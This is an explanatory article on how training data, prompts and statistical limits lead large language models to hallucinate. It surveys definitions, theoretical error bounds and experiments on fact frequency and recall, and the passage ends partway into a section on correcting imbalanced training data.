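# How training data and prompts shape what a large language model says, and why unfamiliar input leads to hallucination

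## What goes into a language model, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The predictions depend on the training data, which developers use to build the model, and on the prompt, which is everything the model receives when it answers, including instructions, the user's question, earlier turns and attached documents. Errors in either can appear in the answer. But models also produce false statements, in fluent and confident prose, when the training data are accurate and the question is fair. People usually call such a statement a "hallucination", though they apply the word to several different failures.

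### One question, token by token

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses the example question "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023?" The correct answer is Jon Fosse, but the model in the example outputs Haruki Murakami, with some plausible remarks about alienation and surrealism.

Before the model can process the question, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, estimates that an English token averages about four characters, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. Common words tend to have their own token, while the tokenizer breaks rarer ones into pieces. *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) examines a vocabulary of 100,256 tokens that includes "trumpet" but not "flugelhorn". The number of tokens also depends on the language and the tokenizer. The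 University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* counts 28 tokens for a Russian request for a train ticket to Tokyo with GPT-4's tokenizer, and 14 with GPT-5's. The pieces still spell the word, so splitting loses nothing by itself, but the tokenizer already treats common and rare text differently at this first step.

Each token has a number. From the sequence of numbers the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until it picks a token that marks the end. For a question *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

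P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

An example with invented figures shows how a wrong name can enter an answer. Suppose the answer so far is "The winner was", and (treating each name as one token) the model gives "Jon" a probability of 70%, "Haruki" 20% and everything else 10%. A system that always takes the most probable token will output "Jon". A system that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, which makes the prose more varied, will output "Haruki" one time in five. "Haruki" then becomes part of the input, so "Murakami" is nearly certain to follow, and the most likely continuation is a sentence about Murakami's novels. If training had made "Haruki" the most probable token, the first system would be wrong every time. Neither system checks the Nobel records. The probabilities describe which text is likely to follow, which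 depends only indirectly on what is true.

### Where the content enters

Those probabilities come first from pretraining, the largest stage of training. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, begins its account of language models with pretraining. In the standard version, developers minimise the average of −log P(actual next token), which treats false sentences the same as true ones.

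OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources of training material: publicly available internet content, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. In OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* the company puts the quantity at trillions of words and stresses that the finished model keeps no access to them. So the model can't check its answer against the page that mentioned Fosse. Whatever remains of that page is in the parameters. (Some text does survive there more or less whole, since models can reproduce passages that recur often in their training data.)

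Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, using example answers, human or automated ratings, and rewards. It changes the same parameters as pretraining, so it can add new facts and errors. It also affects how readily the model abstains, which means declining to answer, outputting "I don't know" or asking for more information. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and both developers and their customers may do it.

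The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. If a user corrects the Murakami answer, the correction affects the rest of that conversation. It affects later conversations only if the product stores it and puts it back into the prompt. Retrieval also works through the prompt. When a user asks a question, software searches the web or a document collection and adds what it finds to the prompt. For a model whose training data end in 2022, information about Fosse's prize must come from retrieval or from the user. Retrieved text shifts the probabilities, as does the rest of the prompt, but it doesn't settle the answer. Liu and colleagues point out that a model may still misinterpret a retrieved fact, or fail to resolve a conflict between that fact and what it learned in training.

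### Breaking "quality" into parts

The idea that bad input ruins output is older than electronic computers. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating machines in the nineteenth century, recalled people asking whether wrong figures put into the machine would produce right answers. The phrase "garbage in, garbage out" was in print by 10 November 1957, in an Indiana newspaper article reproduced in Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022). In the article, army programmer William Mellin explains that "If the programmer made mistakes the machine will make mistakes." Many accounts credit the phrase to George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor, but he dated it to 1958 or 1959 and wasn't sure he was the first to use it. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* traces the credit to an anonymous Wikipedia edit from 2007. A book printed the same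 story three years later, and Wikipedia cited that book as its source in 2011.

Taken literally, the rule runs in one direction. It doesn't follow that good input gives good output, and statistical theory gives reasons to expect some errors even from accurate data. "Garbage" is also too vague to test. For training text it covers at least five properties:

- **Accuracy:** whether the statements are true.
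- **Coverage:** whether the text deals with a subject at all, and how broadly.
- **Repetition:** how often a fact or passage appears.
- **Cleanliness:** whether the text is free of stray markup, garbled characters and advertising.
- **Origin:** who or what wrote it, including whether an earlier model produced it or someone planted it to corrupt the training, which is data poisoning.

The Fuechsel story does well on some of these properties and badly on others. At least five books tell it, and the text is clean and readable, so a filter for garbled pages would not remove it. But it is doubtful that Fuechsel deserves the credit, and the apparent agreement may stem largely from one edit. Coverage can be poor even when no sentence in the data is false. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, cite work in which models responded to Arabic prompts with ravioli, whiskey and the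 name Roseanne. They attribute these responses to a Western skew in the data. Treating the properties separately lets an experimenter vary one at a time, for example by adding copies of a statement without changing whether it is true.

Prompts have their own list of possible defects, and *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of nearly all of them. "Generate test cases" is incomplete because it leaves out the format, scope and criteria. "Make it better" is unclear. A prompt has a false premise if it states that a function always returns a positive integer when the function can return negative integers. A prompt that contains a whole log file when the user needs a summary of one event includes irrelevant material.

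How complete a prompt needs to be depends on its purpose. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) describes a developer's detailed instructions for a travel assistant, which cover its task, its tone and how it should handle ambiguity. They still don't specify whether it should mention visa rules or bad weather. A single user can ask again, but the developer's prompt has to work for every traveller. A request can also be clear but have no answer in the available material. *PremiseSQL* (2026), a test built on questions to databases, classifies such requests as "beyond ability", with separate categories for unclear wording, contradictions and missing premises.

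### False about the world, or unsupported by the source

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article reporting that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts two ways the summary could go wrong. If it says the FDA rejected the vaccine, it contradicts the article, and researchers call this an intrinsic hallucination. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the article neither supports nor refutes, such as a claim that China started testing a COVID-19 vaccine, and the addition may well be true. The Nobel question comes without an article, so an answer can only be checked against facts about the world.

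Usage has shifted between these standards. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers in machine translation first used "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. As models began answering open questions, the word came to mean fluent text that is factually wrong. A definition that covers all these uses is a plausible, confidently stated claim that is false or unsupported by the supplied source.

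*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output inconsistent with the prompt (intrinsic) or with the training data (extrinsic, as the paper redefines it). It treats being wrong about the world as a separate problem, factuality. Three of its examples show where the definitions differ.

| Answer | True of the world? | Consistent with the supplied source? | Hallucination for Bang and colleagues? |
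|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics, from a model with data up to September 2023 | No, Paris did in 2024 | No source supplied | No, it matches the training data |
| Paris hosted the 2024 Games, after a document in which they took place on Mars | Yes | No | Yes, intrinsic |
| A description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist | No | No source supplied | Yes, extrinsic |

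The wide definition counts all three as hallucinations. There is a good practical reason to prefer the narrow one, since an outdated answer needs newer information, while a model that invents a bookshop should have declined to answer. But applying the narrow definition requires knowing what a model was trained on, and outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues address this by drawing questions from Wikipedia and assuming that developers trained on it. Their definition also excludes any falsehood that some part of the training data supports, so it leaves out the clearest cases of models repeating errors they were trained on.

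Liu and colleagues instead ask evaluators to state their standard. An evaluator has to specify a reference world *W* (a document, a database, the real world), which part of it the model can see, and a policy *P* for conflicts between sources. Each claim *c* in the answer to input *x* then gets a value T(*x*, *c*) of true, false or unknown, and the answer hallucinates if at least one claim is false. Suppose a prompt says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. That answer is wrong if the reference world is the prompt, but right if it is the real world. This seems the most useful of the proposals, but the evaluator still has to decide whether claims that the source omits count as false. If they don't, the COVID-19 sentence in the Ebola summary is "unknown" and therefore not a hallucination.

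Other researchers sort errors by how they arise, but their terms conflict. A 2024 paper in *Nature*, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, uses "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model given identical instructions each time sometimes names the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes as KRAS G12D. The paper separates these arbitrary errors from consistent ones that a model picks up from bad data. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the same word for almost the opposite, errors that persist no matter what one changes when asking the question. Results about "confabulation" from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

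Critics object to the word "hallucination" because in people it means a perception without a stimulus, and a language model's error need not involve anything like perception. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review the objections and the proposed replacements, including "mirage", which attributes the illusion to the user instead of the machine. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue for a more precise metaphor from neurology. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer "bullshit", meaning talk without concern for truth, and in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* they apply it even to ChatGPT's true statements. This fits the mechanism, since the same loop produces both "Jon Fosse" and "Haruki Murakami". But each replacement is also a metaphor,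 and Liu and colleagues are probably right that the existing word is too entrenched to replace.

### Unfamiliar input and flawed prompts

"Why did Haruki Murakami win the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature?" is a flawed prompt because its premise is false, even though its subject is famous and the training data may cover it thoroughly. "Who won the poetry prize at our village fair in 1987?", with the village named and the prize real, is unfamiliar (technically, "out-of-distribution") input, meaning input unlike what was common in the training data. Rewording that question won't help, so the model must either be given a document containing the answer or abstain. A prompt can also have both problems, as with a question about the Storyhouse bookshop, which has a false premise and no counterpart in the training data. A reader can often spot a flawed prompt by reading it, but whether input is unfamiliar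 depends on the particular model's training data, which the reader usually can't see.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can prove that some errors must occur under stated assumptions, but a commercial model may not meet them. Experiments that change one input and hold the rest fixed give the best evidence of cause, but only for the models and tasks tested. Results from a small model trained on invented biographies may not apply to a large one trained on much of the internet. Measurements of a model's internal activity can show whether it differs between right and wrong answers. To show that the activity causes the error, researchers have to alter it and see whether the answer changes. Field observations, such as those in court filings and hospital records, show that errors reach people and what the consequences are. They seldom give an error rate, because nobody counts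 the unreported answers, and they seldom identify the cause. Tests on a fixed set of questions give error rates and allow comparison between systems, but the rates apply only to those questions and depend on how the test scores wrong answers and abstentions.

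## What statistical theory predicts about errors from accurate data

A language model can produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data is true. In the *Nature* paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove this for models that have done well at pretraining, and conclude that hallucination is "not purely garbage-in garbage-out". Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI.

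Some models never err, which makes the proof harder than it sounds. An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a model that answers "I don't know" to every question and one that recites random passages from its error-free training data. Both do badly at pretraining because they give little or no probability to new text from the same source as their training data. The proof therefore has to connect errors to success at pretraining, and it does so through the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones.

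### Judging statements instead of writing them

The paper's "Is-It-Valid" problem is to label plausible statements, for example about people's birthdays, as valid or invalid. Half of the statements are valid and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from all the plausible errors.

A language model can classify statements as valid or invalid without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text (the product of its token probabilities). A statement counts as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and invalid otherwise. This threshold is the probability each error would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors.

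The theorem needs a few more symbols:

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of errors, with |V| and |E| members.
- *p* is the distribution that the training text comes from. It gives errors no probability at all.
- *p̂* is the model's own distribution, and err = *p̂*(E) is the share of its output that is erroneous.
- *m* is the misclassification rate, the share of the pile that the threshold rule labels wrongly.
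- T is the set of texts to which the model gives more than 1/|E|.
- δ = |*p̂*(T) − *p*(T)| is the gap between the model and the training source in the total probability of T.

Theorem 1 then states that

err ≥ 2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

This lower bound holds for any model, whatever its architecture. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is about 0.003, since there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. δ is a weak measure of calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often things turn out to be true, and pretraining tends to make it small. When both terms are small, the error rate is at least about twice the misclassification rate.

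The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and the proof relates both to what the model generates. The first is accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but the classifier accepts it only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Each wrongly accepted statement therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to *m*.

The classifier may also reject valid statements. Suppose the rejected ones make up a share *r* of the training source, and therefore *r*/2 of the pile. By the definition of δ, the model puts at least *r* − δ of its probability on texts below the threshold. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and each has probability at most 1/|E|, so at least *r* − δ − |V|/|E| falls on errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

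In an invented example, a source states the birthdays of 100 people equally often, so each true statement has a probability of 1%, and there are 36,400 possible false ones. The training data include 80 of the birthdays. The model gives each of those 80 a probability of 1% and spreads the other 20% evenly over all 365 dates for each of the remaining 20 people. Each statement about those 20 people gets a probability of 1/36,500, just under the threshold of 1/36,400, so the classifier rejects all of these statements, including the 20 true ones. Those 20 make up 10% of the pile. With *m* = 0.10 and δ = 0, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 19.7%. The actual rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

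The same model could cut its errors to zero by moving that 20% of its probability to "I don't know". T would then hold all of the model's probability but only 80% of the source's, so δ would be 0.2 and the bound would drop just below zero. The theorem permits this, but pretraining discourages it because a model that gives a true statement no probability incurs an infinite loss when new text contains that statement.

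### From facts seen once to a minimum error rate

In the example, we knew that 20 birthdays were missing. A developer has no complete list of facts to compare with the training data, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the missing share using only the sample.

If one training example is removed at random, its fact is missing from the rest only when the example was a singleton, the only statement of that fact. The share of singletons therefore estimates the probability that a fresh example from the same source would state something new, which statisticians call the missing mass. A fact with probability *q* is absent from *N* examples with probability (1 − *q*)ᴺ, so it adds *q*(1 − *q*)ᴺ to the expected missing mass. It adds *q*(1 − *q*)ᴺ⁻¹ to the expected share of singletons. Summed over all facts, the two expected values differ by at most 1/*N*.

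To get from missing facts to errors, Kalai and colleagues define "arbitrary facts". Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks uniformly from a list of possible answers, independently of every other question. The training data answer some questions and may contain honest abstentions on others. If they never answer a question, they carry no information about its answer. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* therefore imagines that chance picks the answer only after training has finished. However the classifier has labelled the possible answers, on average it then misclassifies half of what that question contributes to the pile. Theorem 1 doubles the half, so the whole missing mass becomes error, apart from some corrections. With at least 99% probability,

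err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if it varies between questions). The 2 is the number of valid responses, which are the right answer and an abstention. The term with *N* accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had proved a similar bound for models that generate text without a prompt and can't abstain. Its example was a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. If half of all such posts in the training data state something that appears there only once, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it describes.

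The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, not by the number of distinct facts. If eight of ten examples give Einstein's birthday and the other two each give a different fact from a separate obituary, the singleton rate is 20%, although two of the three distinct facts appear only once.

### The birthday bound in numbers

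In the paper's summary, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The full bound is weaker by an amount that depends on *N*. The table uses a singleton rate (sr) of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and δ = 0. Its last column comes from the second half of the same theorem, which describes a calibrated method whose error rate is at most sr − sr/365 + 13/√*N*.

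| Training examples (*N*) | Finite-sample term | Error rate is at least | A calibrated method can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | no information (below zero) | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |

For a million examples, the bound is 20% − 0.55% − 11.79% ≈ 7.7%. This guarantee is loose, and a δ of 0.08 would eliminate it. The bound rises above zero only at about 330,000 examples. At 100 million it's close to the simple reading, and the best calibrated method can't do much better than the bound. The theorem guarantees errors only when the singleton rate is above 12.3% for a million examples, or above 2.0% for 100 million.

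Pretraining data run to trillions of words, so the finite-sample term is probably negligible for broad kinds of fact, but it could matter if one applied the bound separately to something narrow, such as the birthdays of chess players. Nearly all national capitals appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero. Models rarely get capitals wrong, but a lower bound of zero is compatible with any error rate. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely corroborate the relationship between singletons, calibration and errors.

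### Models that represent a task badly

A classifier can fail because it is missing facts or because it is the wrong kind of classifier. For example, no straight line can separate the inside of a circle from the outside, no matter how much data it is fitted to.

The paper's example is the trigram model, the dominant kind of language model in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two words before it. The prompt "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model gives the same predictions for both. If it gives "her mind" a probability *q* and "his mind" 1 − *q*, it is wrong 1 − *q* of the time on the first prompt and *q* of the time on the second, which averages to one half for any *q*.

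For questions with *C* choices, exactly one of them correct, and no option to abstain, the general result is err ≥ 2(1 − 1/*C*) × opt, where opt is the misclassification rate of the best classifier one can build from that family of models. For the trigram, *C* = 2 and opt = ½, which again gives ½. The bound doesn't include δ, so giving up calibration doesn't lower it either. Using more of the preceding words does reduce errors, but the amount of data an n-gram model needs grows exponentially with the number of words it uses.

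Letter counting may be a modern example of an error caused by how a model represents its input. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume in their preprint, the difference suggests that the error came from the representation rather than a missing fact. But the comparison wasn't controlled, and they acknowledge that unfamiliar input may have contributed, since few people write down questions like this.

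### Invented references

Made-up books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations, but the singleton account doesn't explain them well. Authors want people to find their work, so a title tends to appear on a personal web page, a CV, a publisher's site and several indexes. Kalai and Vempala note that this is often true even of papers nobody cites. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, and they conclude that it isn't statistically necessary for a model to invent them.

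This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only gives a minimum error rate, but it does mean that something else is producing a prominent class of errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity, since the model's parameters must also hold many other kinds of information. The *Nature* paper suggests a poor representation, and says that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training data. Both explanations are plausible, but neither paper measures how much these causes contribute.

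The singleton rate may also depend on what counts as a fact. A paper's title might appear fifty times in the training data, while the statement that the paper supports a particular medical or legal point appears once or never. People who ask a chatbot for a reference usually want a paper that supports a particular point, so the relevant singleton rate could be much higher than a count of titles suggests, though this is also a conjecture.

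### How well the assumptions hold

Calibration matters most, because the bounds shrink one for one as δ grows. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A small δ is a weaker requirement, because δ measures only the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training source give to the single set T. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If we multiply the model's probabilities for everything in T by a factor *s*, then rescale so that all probabilities again sum to one, the slope of the training loss at *s* = 1 is *p̂*(T) − *p*(T), which has size δ. If the slope isn't zero, a slightly different *s* would lower the loss, and training will make that change if the model is flexible enough.

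Most measurements on real models are of quantities related to δ, not δ itself. OpenAI's curves for GPT-4 show that it was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports more than 650 evaluations that group answers by meaning. Pretrained models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. They became miscalibrated on mathematics problems when they wrote out their reasoning first. So the assumption looks good for short factual answers from pretrained models, the case the singleton bound covers.

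The effect of post-training is less clear. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models are significantly worse calibrated after instruction tuning (post-training on following instructions) and identifies post-training as the root cause. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares eight models before and after instruction tuning, on 500 examples of identifying what a user wants. Calibration got worse in five models and better in three, and in two of those three the calibration error roughly halved. The second study covers only one narrow task, but it shows that tuning doesn't always harm calibration.

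Poor calibration isn't a sign that a model hallucinates less. A model can be miscalibrated because it abstains where the training text would have supplied an answer, which reduces errors, or because it is overconfident, which doesn't. When the miscalibration δ is large, the theorem no longer guarantees errors, but the model can still make them.

Real facts are also less arbitrary than the theorem assumes. Kalai and Vempala point out that some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learns this habit may hallucinate less about what they ate. Their version of the bound still holds when facts are somewhat dependent on each other, but it weakens as the facts become more predictable. Birthdays are nearly as arbitrary as the theorem assumes. Even if a text gives someone's star sign, about thirty dates remain, and a guess among them will be wrong about 29 times in 30.

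The theorem also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect that multiple phrasings would lead to more hallucination. I think measurement is the bigger difficulty, since anyone measuring the singleton rate of a real corpus has to decide whether "born on 7 March" and "turned 80 last Tuesday" state the same fact. Kalai and Vempala concede that their own measure of calibration, which works on meanings, is computationally intractable for many models.

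Finally, the bound assumes that the questions people ask follow the same distribution as the questions in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say that one may expect even higher error rates when it fails. That seems right if users ask about more obscure things than the training text covers. If they mostly ask about famous people, though, the error rate could fall well below the bound. The preprint lists unfamiliar prompts, such as asking whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, as a separate source of error but gives no bound for them.

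### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that hallucination is unavoidable, using a proof that involves no probabilities. They assume that every input has exactly one correct output, and they count any mismatch as a hallucination. They number all the models, in every state of their training, from 0 upward, and number all possible inputs the same way. They then define the correct answer to input 0 as something other than model 0's output, the correct answer to input 1 as something other than model 1's output, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. If the correct answer to input *i* instead differs from the outputs of all the models from 0 to *i*, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

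The proof is valid, but it constructs its "correct answers" to defeat the models, so it doesn't show that models must fail on questions about birthdays or drug doses. Xu and colleagues do name some natural tasks that no model with limited running time can do, such as listing every string of *n* characters from a two-letter alphabet, which takes time exponential in *n*. They also make two large concessions: a model that never answers doesn't hallucinate, and their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that receives external information, for example from a database.

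Being wrong on infinitely many inputs may not matter much, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability, as Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Suppose half of all questions people ask are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three, and so on. There are infinitely many possible questions of more than twenty words, but together they make up less than one in a million of the questions people ask. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough correct training data, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes.

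Their proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer it receives and outputs nothing for any other question. The data it needs grow exponentially with the length of the questions, so nobody could build it for ordinary conversation, and they don't propose to. The proof succeeds as a reply to Xu and colleagues, but it gives little reason to expect accuracy on rare facts, because it requires training data that cover almost every question anyone is likely to ask. A high singleton rate is a sign that the data don't.

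Kalai and Vempala write that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", despite their paper's title. Their bound applies to calibrated models, and post-training can trade calibration for fewer errors. The 2025 preprint shows that hallucination is avoidable with the example of a question-and-answer database combined with a calculator. This system answers a fixed set of questions, does sums, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. In a 2025 talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala says that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

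Giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study a simpler property, the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, a model that gives any probability to such statements will very likely hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone won't fix this while the model keeps producing unseen statements. This result depends on all unseen statements being equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for facts like people's lunches and birthdays, but not for arithmetic, where a model can produce a new and correct inequality by following a rule. So to avoid hallucinating about arbitrary facts, a model has to stick to what its training data contain, get the answer from somewhere else, or abstain.

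The claim that hallucination is inevitable is therefore false for language models in general, but much more defensible for a model that has to answer every question from its parameters alone. Xu and colleagues say their practical conclusion applies only to models that eventually answer something outside their training data. Researchers still disagree about how useful a model can be if it abstains whenever it should. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, argues that abstaining correctly needn't require a large model. For example, a model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little must estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Current models still give many wrong answers when they should abstain, which Kalai and colleagues attribute partly to benchmarks that give an abstention the same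 score as an error.

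## Experiments on how often facts appear and how text is cleaned

### Varying the singleton rate

If the singleton bound is right, a well-calibrated model should make more errors as more of its training facts appear only once. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this with training sets that contained only true statements but repeated them to different degrees. ("Monofact" is another word for a singleton.)

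Miao and Kearns first used facts from the film database IMDb. Each fact was a row of six items: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They gave each row a random number of copies, drawn from a Pareto distribution, in which most draws are small and a few are very large. Changing the shape of that distribution changes how many rows end up as singletons. They then sampled 10,000 rows and used them to train a bigram model, which predicts each item from the one before it. The model generated 10,000 rows, and they counted any false row as a hallucination.

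As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with the bound, which is the singleton rate minus miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose. When every fact was a singleton, miscalibration must have accounted for roughly the other 50 percentage points.

Some of these errors probably come from the bigram model's crude design. It picks the year from the genre alone, so it can easily give one film the year of another. Miao and Kearns report that models using more of the preceding items hallucinate less, but that the relationship between hallucination and singletons stays the same.

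They also fine-tuned four language models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, all with fewer than a billion parameters. The training text consisted of 10,000 invented biographies written in a handful of standard wordings, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Here too, the models hallucinated less when there were fewer singletons, and they also learned faster.

### Why repeating a few examples helped

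Miao and Kearns then held the singleton rate fixed and repeated a small part of the training data. In the bigram model, they added one count for each pair of neighbouring items in the chosen rows. Doing this for 312 rows, about 6% of the training set, halved the hallucination rate in some cases, and the effect was largest where singletons were common. Doing it for every row changed nothing, because the extra counts cancel out when the program turns counts into probabilities.

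They trained T5-Small on biographies with a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%. In their explanation, repetition makes the model overconfident about the repeated facts. Probability moves to those facts from the uncertain region where singletons and plausible falsehoods look alike, so the model generates statements from that region less often. Calibration gets worse, as one would expect from the bound.

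By a rough calculation, a change of subject alone could account for a drop of about a third in hallucination. Five hundred biographies repeated ten times make up about a third of what the model sees in the final stage. If they also make up a third of its output and it reproduces them correctly, hallucination falls by about that much even if the model has learned nothing about anyone else. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. When the prompt named a person and asked for a birthday or an employer, the error rate ended up about where it was before the repetition, whereas ordinary training would have kept lowering it slowly. Chatbot users usually choose the subject themselves, so they might benefit little. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model treated this way may bring up the repeated facts too often.

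The effect of timing varied by model. Repetition at the end of training increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages had little or no effect on any of the four models. GPT-2 is closer in design to current chatbots than T5 is, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to what developers can expect today.

### Facts that are learned but hard to recall

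Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked a small 44-million-parameter model as it learned invented biographies. The model first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace is. Its performance then stopped improving for a while before it began to connect particular people with particular facts. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

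Mentioning some people much more often than others shortened the pause, but it then slowed learning about the rarely mentioned people. Training on a subset of the people first and on everyone later avoided much of this trade-off, and the model learned more overall. So mentioning every fact equally often isn't always best, even when all the facts matter equally.

The model began to hallucinate at the same time as it learned facts about individuals. Before that, its predictions about people who weren't in its training data matched the overall statistics, which is the best possible prediction for an unfamiliar person. Afterward, it made confident but wrong predictions about such people, though with less confidence than for people in its training data.

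The standard references for the finding that large models do badly on rare facts are Kandpal and colleagues (2023) and Mallen and colleagues (2023). The latter introduced PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects. Researchers usually interpreted the finding to mean that models lack the capacity to store rare facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that this is no longer true of the strongest models.

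Researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact, about 100 words on average, and asked it to supply the missing name or date. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may be able to name the club where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk) but not the band that played its first gig there.

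Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. But when it answered without intermediate reasoning, it recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-viewed. Reasoning before answering narrowed that gap from about 21 points to 12.5. The older explanation, that models fail to store the facts, still holds for small models. Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts in its one-billion-parameter version and 23% in its 27-billion-parameter version.

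This doesn't conflict with the singleton bound, which concerns facts that the training data may not contain. A fact in Wikipedia has probably reached a large model many times, through Wikipedia and copies of it. Page views also measure how popular a subject is with readers, which is only loosely related to how often the subject appears in training text. Calderon and colleagues add a second kind of error, in which the training data contain the fact and the model has stored it, but the model fails to recall it when asked an ordinary question.

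### An attempt to correct the imbalance

*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) attributes factual hallucination mainly to some facts appearing much more often than others in training data. In its example, a body of text contains "Brand A shoes are red" 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model can do well on this text by learning that "shoes are" leads to "red" and ignoring the brand.
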